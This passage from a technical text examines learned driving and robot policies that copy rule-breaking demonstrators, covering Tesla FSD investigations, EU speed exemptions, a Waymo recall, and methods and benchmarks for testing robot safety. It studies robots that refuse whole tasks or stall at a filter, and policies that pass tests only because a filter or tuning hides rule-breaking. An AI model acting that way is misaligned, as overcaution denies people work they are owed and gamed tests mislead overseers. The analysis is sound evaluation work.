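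The same page describes a test of the result. Between June and November 2025, Tesla ran FSD on fixed routes through six European cities, with a safety driver who stepped in when necessary. At stop signs, where FSD had to stop completely and give way properly, it needed no intervention in 2,516 of 2,707 cases, or 93%. Of the 24 kinds of interaction tested, only keeping out of bus lanes had a lower rate. Tesla classes none of the 191 failures as safety-critical, and the drivers may have stepped in for reasons other than an incomplete stop or let some slow rolls pass. Still, 93% is so far above 0.5% that the special training probably changed the behaviour a great deal, though not completely.

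### The American investigation

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD), covering about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two main types, driving into junctions against a red light and moving into lanes of oncoming traffic. The agency started with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction against a red light. Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted on the problem there.

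The cars probably did not learn most of these violations from people. Drivers often roll through stop signs, but they seldom stop at a red light and then drive through it, as some of these cars appeared to do. Some of the complaints allege that the car failed to detect or display the right signal, which suggests faulty perception, and deleting bad demonstrations would not help with that.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, sent on 3 December 2025, asks Tesla for data that could separate the causes. The request covers a timeline of each crash, including how the system read the signals and signs, whether that reading was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do next. The fault lies in the policy if the system registered a red light and the car planned to cross anyway, and in perception if the system registered a red light as green. By the time of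 the request, the agency had 62 complaints, up from 44 when it opened the investigation, although publicity may explain part of the rise. It also asked how many miles the cars had driven with FSD engaged, which is needed to turn complaints into a rate. NHTSA had not yet decided whether the behaviour was a safety defect.

In its investigation, NHTSA also tests the argument that a supervising driver makes violations acceptable. The agency accepts that the driver is fully responsible, including for obeying traffic laws, so it focuses on whether FSD acts so unexpectedly, or with so little warning, that even an attentive driver cannot intervene in time.

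### Tesla's request to keep up with traffic

Tesla added the rolling-stop exception before discussing it with the regulator, but in Europe it had to ask first. UN Regulation 171 governs driver-assistance systems there, and Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law allows exemptions for new technology that the existing rules don't fit. The fifth of Tesla's five requests would let FSD in certain cases exceed the detected speed limit to drive at a speed appropriate to the surrounding traffic.

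Tesla argues that its neural network is incompatible with deterministic rules because it imitates high-quality, safe human driving and plans by continuous probabilistic optimisation. This argument is weak for speed, because a car's speed is easy to measure and a filter of the kind described earlier could cap it whatever the network outputs.

Tesla supports the fifth request with an analysis of 708 randomly selected moments from its European engineering fleet. In each, the car was exceeding the detected speed limit and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction nearby. After excluding low-speed cases, Tesla reports that the car was at or below the median speed of the surrounding traffic in 98% of the remaining 680. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle. Tesla concludes that the function corrects for wrongly detected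 limits without causing excessive speeding.

These figures show that the car did not stand out from the traffic, but not that its speed was lawful or safe. If three cars on a road with a 50 km/h limit are travelling at 62, 65 and 70 km/h, FSD could drive at 64 km/h and count as a success. Some of the agreement also comes from the choice of moments, because a car following another can't go faster than it for long. The study has no measure of crashes. Its description also includes no comparison between the detected limit and the one on the sign, so we can't tell how often the function was correcting an error and how often it was speeding.

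A car that matches the flow of traffic uses other drivers' conduct as its standard, just as some methods set a learner's cost limit at the demonstrators' average. The car's demonstrations come live from the vehicles around it. If many cars had this function, they would also be following each other, and fewer cars would be left to slow the traffic down.

Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile on North American roads with FSD than in Teslas that people drove by hand with active safety features on. The company acknowledges that these observational comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. It also reports no collisions due to FSD in about one million test miles in Europe. However, its operators drove about two million miles there by hand without a collision, so the European record doesn't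 show that FSD is safer than a careful driver.

Greece's transport ministry accused Tesla of relying on data from across the Atlantic, according to InsideEVs, but conceded that FSD should bring a very significant drop in accidents. Both points can be right, and a car that crashes less often overall may still be more dangerous because it speeds. Testing this would require comparing FSD with and without the function that lets it speed. Tesla controls that function by software, so it could randomly assign cars on the same roads to keep to the limit or match traffic, and count injuries to people inside and outside the car.

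### Objections to the speed functions

European Teslas came with two speed functions (Claims Journal, 2026). Contextual Max Speed adjusts to the flow of traffic, and Speed Offset lets the driver choose a speed above the legal limit. Tesla's fifth request describes Contextual Max Speed, but none of its five requests describes an offset that the driver sets. Tesla defends Speed Offset by saying that the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

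The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit road-safety organisation, asked the European Commission and the member states to reject both functions. ETSC argues in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (29 September 2026) that the offset is unlawful under existing regulations. Sweden had raised similar concerns. In June, GoAuto (2026) quoted a spokesperson who understood that Sweden would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the ability to speed, though the agency representing Sweden was still assessing its position. An Estonian official was also concerned about speeding, but Estonia approved FSD because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility.

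### Misread limits and copied speeding

A Belgian test put that reliance on the driver in doubt. Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km over three days in July 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters report from September, FSD exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. A car has more than twice as much kinetic energy at that speed as at 30 km/h.

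The screen often showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h sign but still displayed a limit of 50. Landymore (2026) reports in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* that the wrong limit appeared in 90% of the zones. FSD also did not show the right limit on any of six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids overtaking cyclists, and the supervising driver had to abort several attempts to overtake. The group found that FSD drove courteously around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

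A car can break a speed limit for several reasons, and each has its own remedy.

| Cause | Speed against the detected limit | Speed against the posted limit | Would a cap at the detected limit help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detected limit is too high | At or below | Above | No |
| The car matches speeding traffic | Above | Above | Yes |
| The driver has set an offset | Above | Above | Yes |
| The detected limit is too low | Above | At or below | No, it would slow the car needlessly |

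Most of the Belgian cases look like the first row. If the system applied the displayed 50 km/h limit, a car at 44 km/h was within it. The car seems to have read the sign correctly but not used it. The average speed alone can't establish the cause, because European approval at the time also let FSD exceed limits by up to 50%, which allows 45 km/h in a 30 zone.

Every car in Tesla's 680 cases was exceeding its detected limit, so the cases could only come from the second and fourth rows, or from the third if drivers had also set offsets. A car at 44 km/h with a detected limit of 50 would not have been in the sample, so the Belgian test and Tesla's study don't contradict each other. An advocacy group ran the Belgian test, which covered only a few days and one region, but the display errors were frequent enough that they probably weren't due to chance.

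These errors weaken the argument that responsibility rests with the driver, because a driver can correct the car only by noticing the sign and disbelieving the screen. Johanna.be compared the display to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry replied that FSD is a learning system that adapts over time, and that the driver remains "100% responsible". The Dutch regulator, RDW, said it would consider the report in its monitoring.

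In November RDW approved a change that Tesla had requested. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that FSD in Europe may now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%. Its top permitted speed falls from 45 to 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, and from 195 to 143 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 130. The change shows that Tesla can put a numerical cap on a learned driver. But if the system mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone, the cap still allows 55 km/h.

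### The European vote

RDW approved FSD in April 2026 for the Netherlands only, and around a dozen countries had provisionally approved it by mid-November. For EU-wide approval, at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour in a technical committee.

The committee had not voted by 5 December 2026. A vote was possible in early October, but the Commission later moved the discussion to 15 December (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). Germany's transport minister backed fast approval in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026), and Tesla offered to rename the system, which it now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. France said in December that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted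 Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). But the Commission still required safety-related changes before any approval (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

The committee can exempt Tesla from a rule about how cars behave, but only the authorities responsible for a street in Brussels can raise its speed limit. After a yes vote, a car could follow traffic at 33 km/h through a 30 km/h zone with the approval of EU regulators, and its driver would still be breaking the law. If most drivers exceed the limit on a stretch of motorway, the road authority may have good reason to measure speeds and crashes there and reconsider the limit, but carmakers and vehicle regulators still have no authority to treat it as advice.

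If the states vote to authorise one company's exemption, it would also become the starting point for a rule that covers every manufacturer. ETSC's letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that EU law would then require the Commission to start adapting the general rules, in this case by proposing amendments to UN Regulation 171. ETSC objects that the committee meets behind closed doors and gives road-safety groups no formal opportunity to ask questions or present evidence. Pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the risk of speeding in towns, so their absence matters more here than it would in a decision about how often a driver has to touch the wheel.

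### When a police officer changes the rule

Sometimes the posted rule is the wrong one to follow. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its vehicles in November 2026 because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes one of the incidents behind California's decision earlier that month to ban the taxis from its freeways. A Waymo taxi tried to drive past a highway patrol car that was running a rolling road block, in which an officer switches on the lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country and is handling the recall with a software update.

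The officer was entitled to suspend the ordinary rules, and no sign or map could have shown this. Hogan notes that other drivers in this position slow down and stay behind the patrol car, even if they have never seen the manoeuvre. Human driving is a good source of demonstrations here because an engineer writing rules from the traffic code might easily leave out the weaving patrol car. Recordings would show how people respond to one, if the data include enough of these rare events.

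When an officer waves drivers through a red light, a checker that uses only the light's color will flag all of them as violating the rule. If the engineer deletes the flagged recordings, the learner loses its examples of how to obey an officer. If the engineer keeps them without noting that an officer was there, the learner has examples of people driving through red lights for no visible reason. The checker therefore needs data on who was directing the traffic as well as what the light showed.

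Hogan asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. The answer can depend on whether the instruction makes the rule stricter or looser. If the car wrongly obeys a stranger who holds up a hand, its passenger usually loses a minute, although someone could abuse this to trap a car. If it wrongly obeys a stranger who waves it into a junction, it may meet cross traffic at full speed. A car should stop for almost anyone, but cross on red only with good evidence that the person has authority and that the other traffic has stopped.

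Regulators can reasonably apply the same asymmetry. NHTSA did not need a crash to object to the rolling stop, because restoring the full stop delayed each driver by a second or two. A company that wants a car to exceed the speed limit is asking for a looser rule that puts people at risk without their agreement. It should have to show that the higher speed does not injure more of them, and the speed of the surrounding traffic is not evidence of that.

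## Testing whether the learner keeps both the goal and the rule

A test of a learned policy has to record separately whether the robot reached its goal and whether it kept the rule the operator wrote. Tesla's speed study, by contrast, judged the car against the surrounding traffic instead of the legal limit.

### What to measure

An operator needs at least five measurements: how often the robot breaks the rule, how often it has an accident, how often it reaches the goal without breaking the rule, how long the trip takes, and how often a safety filter intervenes. The table gives them for six versions of the delivery robot, assuming that a collision ends the trip. Times are averages over finished trips.

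| Version | Trips that break the rule | Collisions | Delivered without a breach | Time | Filter steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect clone | 70% | 1.49% | 30% | 11.8 s | no filter |
| Closest imitator under an average limit | 13.5% | 0.50% | 86% | 15.8 s | no filter |
| Clone, filter stops it at the short route | 0% | 0.09% | 30% | 16.0 s | 70% |
| Clone, filter turns it onto the middle route | 0% | 0.37% | 99.6% | 14.6 s | 70% |
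| Always the middle route | 0% | 0.40% | 99.6% | 14.0 s | no filter |
| Stays in the depot | 0% | 0% | 0% | none | no filter |

The robot that never leaves the depot has the fewest collisions, and the clone is the fastest, so neither collisions nor speed is enough on its own. The best single measure is the share of trips that end in a delivery without a breach, but two versions tie on it at 99.6%. One of them still tries to take the short route on 70% of trips and relies on a filter to stop it. If the filter missed one attempt in ten, the robot would break the rule on 7% of trips, so the operator should know how often the filter intervenes.

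*SafeVLA-Bench* and other recent benchmarks report task success and safety side by side. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts runs into four outcomes, separating cautious failures from those that create a hazard. But a robot that does very little can still look safe. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robot arms on 200 simulated household tasks and recorded whether the arm ever touched a task-relevant object. Before further training, the model π0.5 kept the rules in 78% of runs, but it touched a relevant object in only 41% of runs and broke a rule in 54% of those.

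After training on safe demonstrations, π0.5 touched a relevant object in 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those. The older model π0, trained the same way, went from breaking rules in 17% of its runs to 24%, even though it became safer when it acted. The engineer should therefore also count breaches per opportunity, which for the delivery robot means per arrival at the point where the routes split.

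The baseline for time should be the fastest compliant policy. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a release check for robots that pick up objects, in which a policy must meet five thresholds together, including zero collisions and an average time no more than 1.1 times the baseline. If the delivery engineer used the clone's 11.8 seconds as the baseline, a policy that always took the middle route would fail. A requirement of zero collisions also means little unless it specifies the number of trips, since a robot that always took the short route would pass a 100-trip test 13% of the time.

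Counting breaches doesn't measure how severe they are. Fan and colleagues found that, of nine policies tested on kitchen tasks, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes but the worst severity score. A test also has to check every control step, because in a typical tabletop run that exceeded a force limit, the force never stayed above the limit for more than one step.

### How many trips a test needs

If a robot has collision risk p on each trip, the chance of n trips without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the trips are independent. To support a 0.5% limit at 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a robot exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

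$$0.995^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995} \approx 597.6.$$

The robot therefore needs 598 trips without a collision. Roughly, n clean trips support a limit of 3/n. The robot needs 947 trips if the test allows one collision and 1,258 if it allows two.

The engineer has to choose one of these tests in advance. If the plan is to stop after 598 clean trips but continue to 947 if one collision occurs, a robot exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Testing several versions and keeping one that passes causes a larger error. If five versions are all exactly at the limit, there is a 23% chance that at least one completes 598 clean trips. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the related problem of developers having already tuned a system to pass the test. *Physical AI* describes sequential tests that let an engineer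 stop early while still controlling the error.

Good robots also often fail the 598-trip test. A robot that always takes the long route has a fifth of the permitted risk, but it would pass only 55% of the time. The middle route's 0.4% risk is much closer to the 0.5% limit, so the engineer would need about 29,000 trips, including more than 100 collisions, to have an 80% chance of showing that the risk is below the limit.

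Counting breaches takes far fewer trips than counting collisions. If the robot never takes the short route in 598 trips, the engineer can be 95% confident that it takes that route on fewer than 0.5% of trips. Compared with always taking the middle route, a breach rate of 0.5% would add only 0.008 percentage points to the average collision risk. This calculation holds only if the estimated risk of each route is right, so the collision record is still useful for checking those estimates.

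Repeated trips are often not independent. If all 598 take place on one dry afternoon, they provide little evidence about how the robot behaves in rain. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly notes that in tests with unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of runs. If the delivery robot makes 30 trips in each of 20 yards and never breaks the rule, it could still break the rule in up to 14% of yards.

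The same survey recommends a protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues. The engineer writes the success criteria before the test, has someone else score the runs, matches the starting conditions, and mixes the runs of different policies so that the scorer does not know which policy is running. The engineer reports counts instead of percentages. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points over ten trials and about 10 points over 100 trials.

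### Simulation and deliberately dangerous cases

A simulator can run thousands of trips without hurting anyone, but rare collisions are rare there too. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. If conditions x have probability p(x) in reality and q(x) in the simulation, the estimated failure rate over N runs is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } n \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_n)}{q(x_n)}.$$

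Suppose that a pedestrian steps in front of the robot on 1% of trips along the middle route, and that the robot then collides 40% of the time. This accounts for the route's 0.4% risk. If the simulator includes such a pedestrian in half of 1,000 runs, about 200 end in a collision. Weighting each collision by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 again gives an estimate of 0.4%. The standard error is 0.025 percentage points, and ordinary simulation would need about 62,000 runs to reach the same precision.

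The estimate depends on knowing how common the dangerous conditions are. If pedestrians step out on 2% of trips, the real risk is 0.8%, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. The simulation also has to include every kind of failure. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states this as a condition of the method. If the robot also skids on wet leaves and the simulator doesn't model them, the estimate omits those collisions.

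Other methods search for failures without estimating their rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the space of failures. A search that finds no collisions is therefore weak evidence of safety, though any collision it does find gives the engineer something to fix. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two methods found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random simulation found none.

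Success rates can also hide collisions, depending on how the simulator handles contact. *Successful but Unsafe* points out that navigation tests commonly let a robot slide along an obstacle and carry on. In such tests, the paper's collision guard raised the share of successes without a collision by 4 to 12 percentage points but did not change the success rate.

Real trials are therefore still necessary. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats them as the gold standard and looks for confidence intervals that hold even with few real trials. For the delivery robot, the engineer could run the same trips in the yard and in the simulator and check how often the outcomes differ.

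Tests on a real robot need their own safeguards, such as a limit on how far the robot can move in a single action. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which describes software for evaluating robots, cites a test that stopped after a policy based on GPT-6 Astra made several unsafe movements and damaged the hardware. If a safeguard intervenes during a test, the engineer should record a breach, so that the result reflects the policy and not the safeguard.

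### Conditions that need their own trials

An average over ordinary trips can hide a rare situation in which the robot always fails. Four kinds of condition are especially important for a policy that learned from rule-breakers:

1. **Places where the demonstrators took the risky route.** The robot starts where the routes split, and in any unusual situation that led people to take the short route, such as a van in the yard. It should take the middle route.
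2. **The usual safe route blocked.** With the middle route closed, it should take the long one.
3. **No compliant route.** With both closed, it should wait and call someone.
4. **Changed dynamics or sensors.** The robot carries a heavier parcel, has worn brakes or receives distance readings that are 0.1 m too long. It should still keep the rule, even if it has to stop.

Huang and colleagues show why the second condition matters. In their ordinary demonstrations, obstacles stood near the robot but never blocked its path, and the demonstrators did not hit them. Without a filter, the trained policies still hit every obstacle that blocked the robot's path, so avoiding collisions with nearby obstacles was no evidence that the robot could go around one in its way.

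The third condition is easy to overlook because many benchmarks exclude it. *SafeStage*, for example, includes only tasks with at least one safe solution, so its scores can't show whether a robot knows when to stop. Refusal tests fill part of this gap, but their results depend on how the robot receives and carries out its instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, reports results for seven leading AI models in simulation. The models refused 73% of harmful robot requests when users made them in text, 25% when the models had to write a program for the robot, and 18–19% when the models commanded its movements directly. Engineers should therefore test refusal on the interface the robot will use.

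Refusal tests also need harmless requests, because a robot that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful ones. For the delivery robot, the engineer should mix trips that have no compliant route with trips that have one or two.

For the fourth condition, the engineer should change one thing at a time. Peng and colleagues made four variants of each task, each changing the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the positions of objects or the background, while keeping the safety rule the same. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that moving the objects lowered π0.5's success rate only from 58.0% to 56.3% but raised its collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%. None of these variants weakened the robot's brakes, the change that would matter most for a learned constraint that assumes a certain stopping distance.

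### How each failure shows

Each of the following failures can pass a test that measures the wrong thing.

| Failure | What looks fine | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The average is within the limit while single runs break the rule | Mean collision risk is 0.5% | The robot takes the short route on 13.5% of trips |
| The robot stalls at the filter | No breaches, and collisions fall to 0.09% | Up to 70% of parcels never arrive, and the filter steps in repeatedly at the same place |
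| The limit comes from the demonstrators | The robot is as safe as the people it copied | Its 1.49% collision rate is three times the operator's limit |
| An inferred constraint fails on another robot | The first robot never breaks the rule | A robot with weaker brakes can't stop in time, or one with stronger brakes makes needless detours |
| The robot refuses the whole task | No breaches and no collisions | It stays in the depot even when the middle route is open |

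The second and fifth failures look alike in the delivery figures but need different remedies. A robot that stalls at the filter has usually learned too few ways to the goal, and more varied demonstrations may help. A robot that refuses an open route may have an overcautious constraint, or a penalty on danger that outweighs the value of a delivery.

### Benchmarks for learned robot policies

Of the current benchmarks, *SafeStage* is the closest to the delivery robot's problem. Each of its 97 simulated tasks has a direct but unsafe way to reach the goal and at least one safe way, so every violation is avoidable. In 27 tasks the hazard is there from the start, such as a bottle standing on the can the robot has to move. In 40 it arises during the movement, and in 30 it remains afterwards, as when the robot leaves an object unstable. Each policy attempted each task 30 times.

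| Policy | Completed the task | Completed it safely | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 | 52% | 15% | 71% |
| π0.5 | 41% | 11% | 72% |
| DreamZero | 31% | 11% | 65% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 11% | 2% | 79% |

The best policy safely completed about one attempt in seven. Describing the specific hazard in the instruction lowered the average completion rate across the four policies from 34% to 22%, and the safe completion rate from 10% to 6%. The automatic checks seem reliable, since they caught 99% of the violations that people saw in 240 videos, and people agreed with 96% of the violations the checks flagged.

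*LIBERO-Safety* is a broader test with 75 simulated tasks in five groups. Four groups cover physical safety: gripping objects in suitable places, working beside a person, avoiding obstacles on a table, and avoiding a hand that holds an object. The fifth tests whether a model recognises a dangerous instruction. Each group has five tasks at each of three difficulty levels. Cui and colleagues trained eight policies on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, leaving the hardest level out of the training data. A planning program generated most of these demonstrations from a few positions that people had chosen. A run succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal without breaking a safety rule, and the first violation ends the run. The table averages results over the three levels.

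| Policy | Gripping | Beside a person | Obstacles on a table | Hand holding an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 58% | 86% | 59% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 45% | 78% | 52% | 52% |
| VLA-JEPA | 40% | 75% | 50% | 48% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 44% | 72% | 49% | 52% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 38% | 73% | 49% | 51% |
| UniVLA | 23% | 38% | 36% | 22% |
| π0 | 28% | 26% | 4% | 3% |
| OpenVLA | 6% | 9% | 10% | 7% |

Most of the stronger policies' failures involved no collision. At the hardest level of the hand-avoidance group, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of runs and collided in 10%. The other runs failed without a collision, for example because the robot hesitated until time ran out or picked up the wrong object. A planning program that knew the exact positions of everything succeeded in 87% of runs and never collided, so the robot can complete most of the tasks safely.

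In the fifth group's test, two other models judged each instruction from a single image, without moving a robot. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly harmful instructions but only 20% of those with a subtle hazard in the surroundings. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56% and 36%, respectively.

More capable policies are not necessarily safer. Fan and colleagues tested five policies on the same set of simulated kitchen tasks. Success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of runs without a violation stayed between 49% and 52%. Nearly half of each policy's successes broke a rule. In a small trial on a real robot arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were also unsafe.

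These benchmarks don't include demonstrations that break the rule, which are what make the delivery robot's problem difficult. The training data for *LIBERO-Safety* contain only collision-free demonstrations, and Peng and colleagues kept only runs that completed the task and obeyed the rules. In the *LIBERO-Safety* comparison closest to imperfect demonstrations, two policies learned from recordings without obstacles and collided in 60% and 64% of runs. Those demonstrators had nothing to avoid, whereas the delivery robot's demonstrators had a safer route and mostly ignored it. To test a learner on that problem, the engineer has to train it on all 100 recordings, including the 70 that broke the rule, and judge the result by the operator's 0.5% limit.
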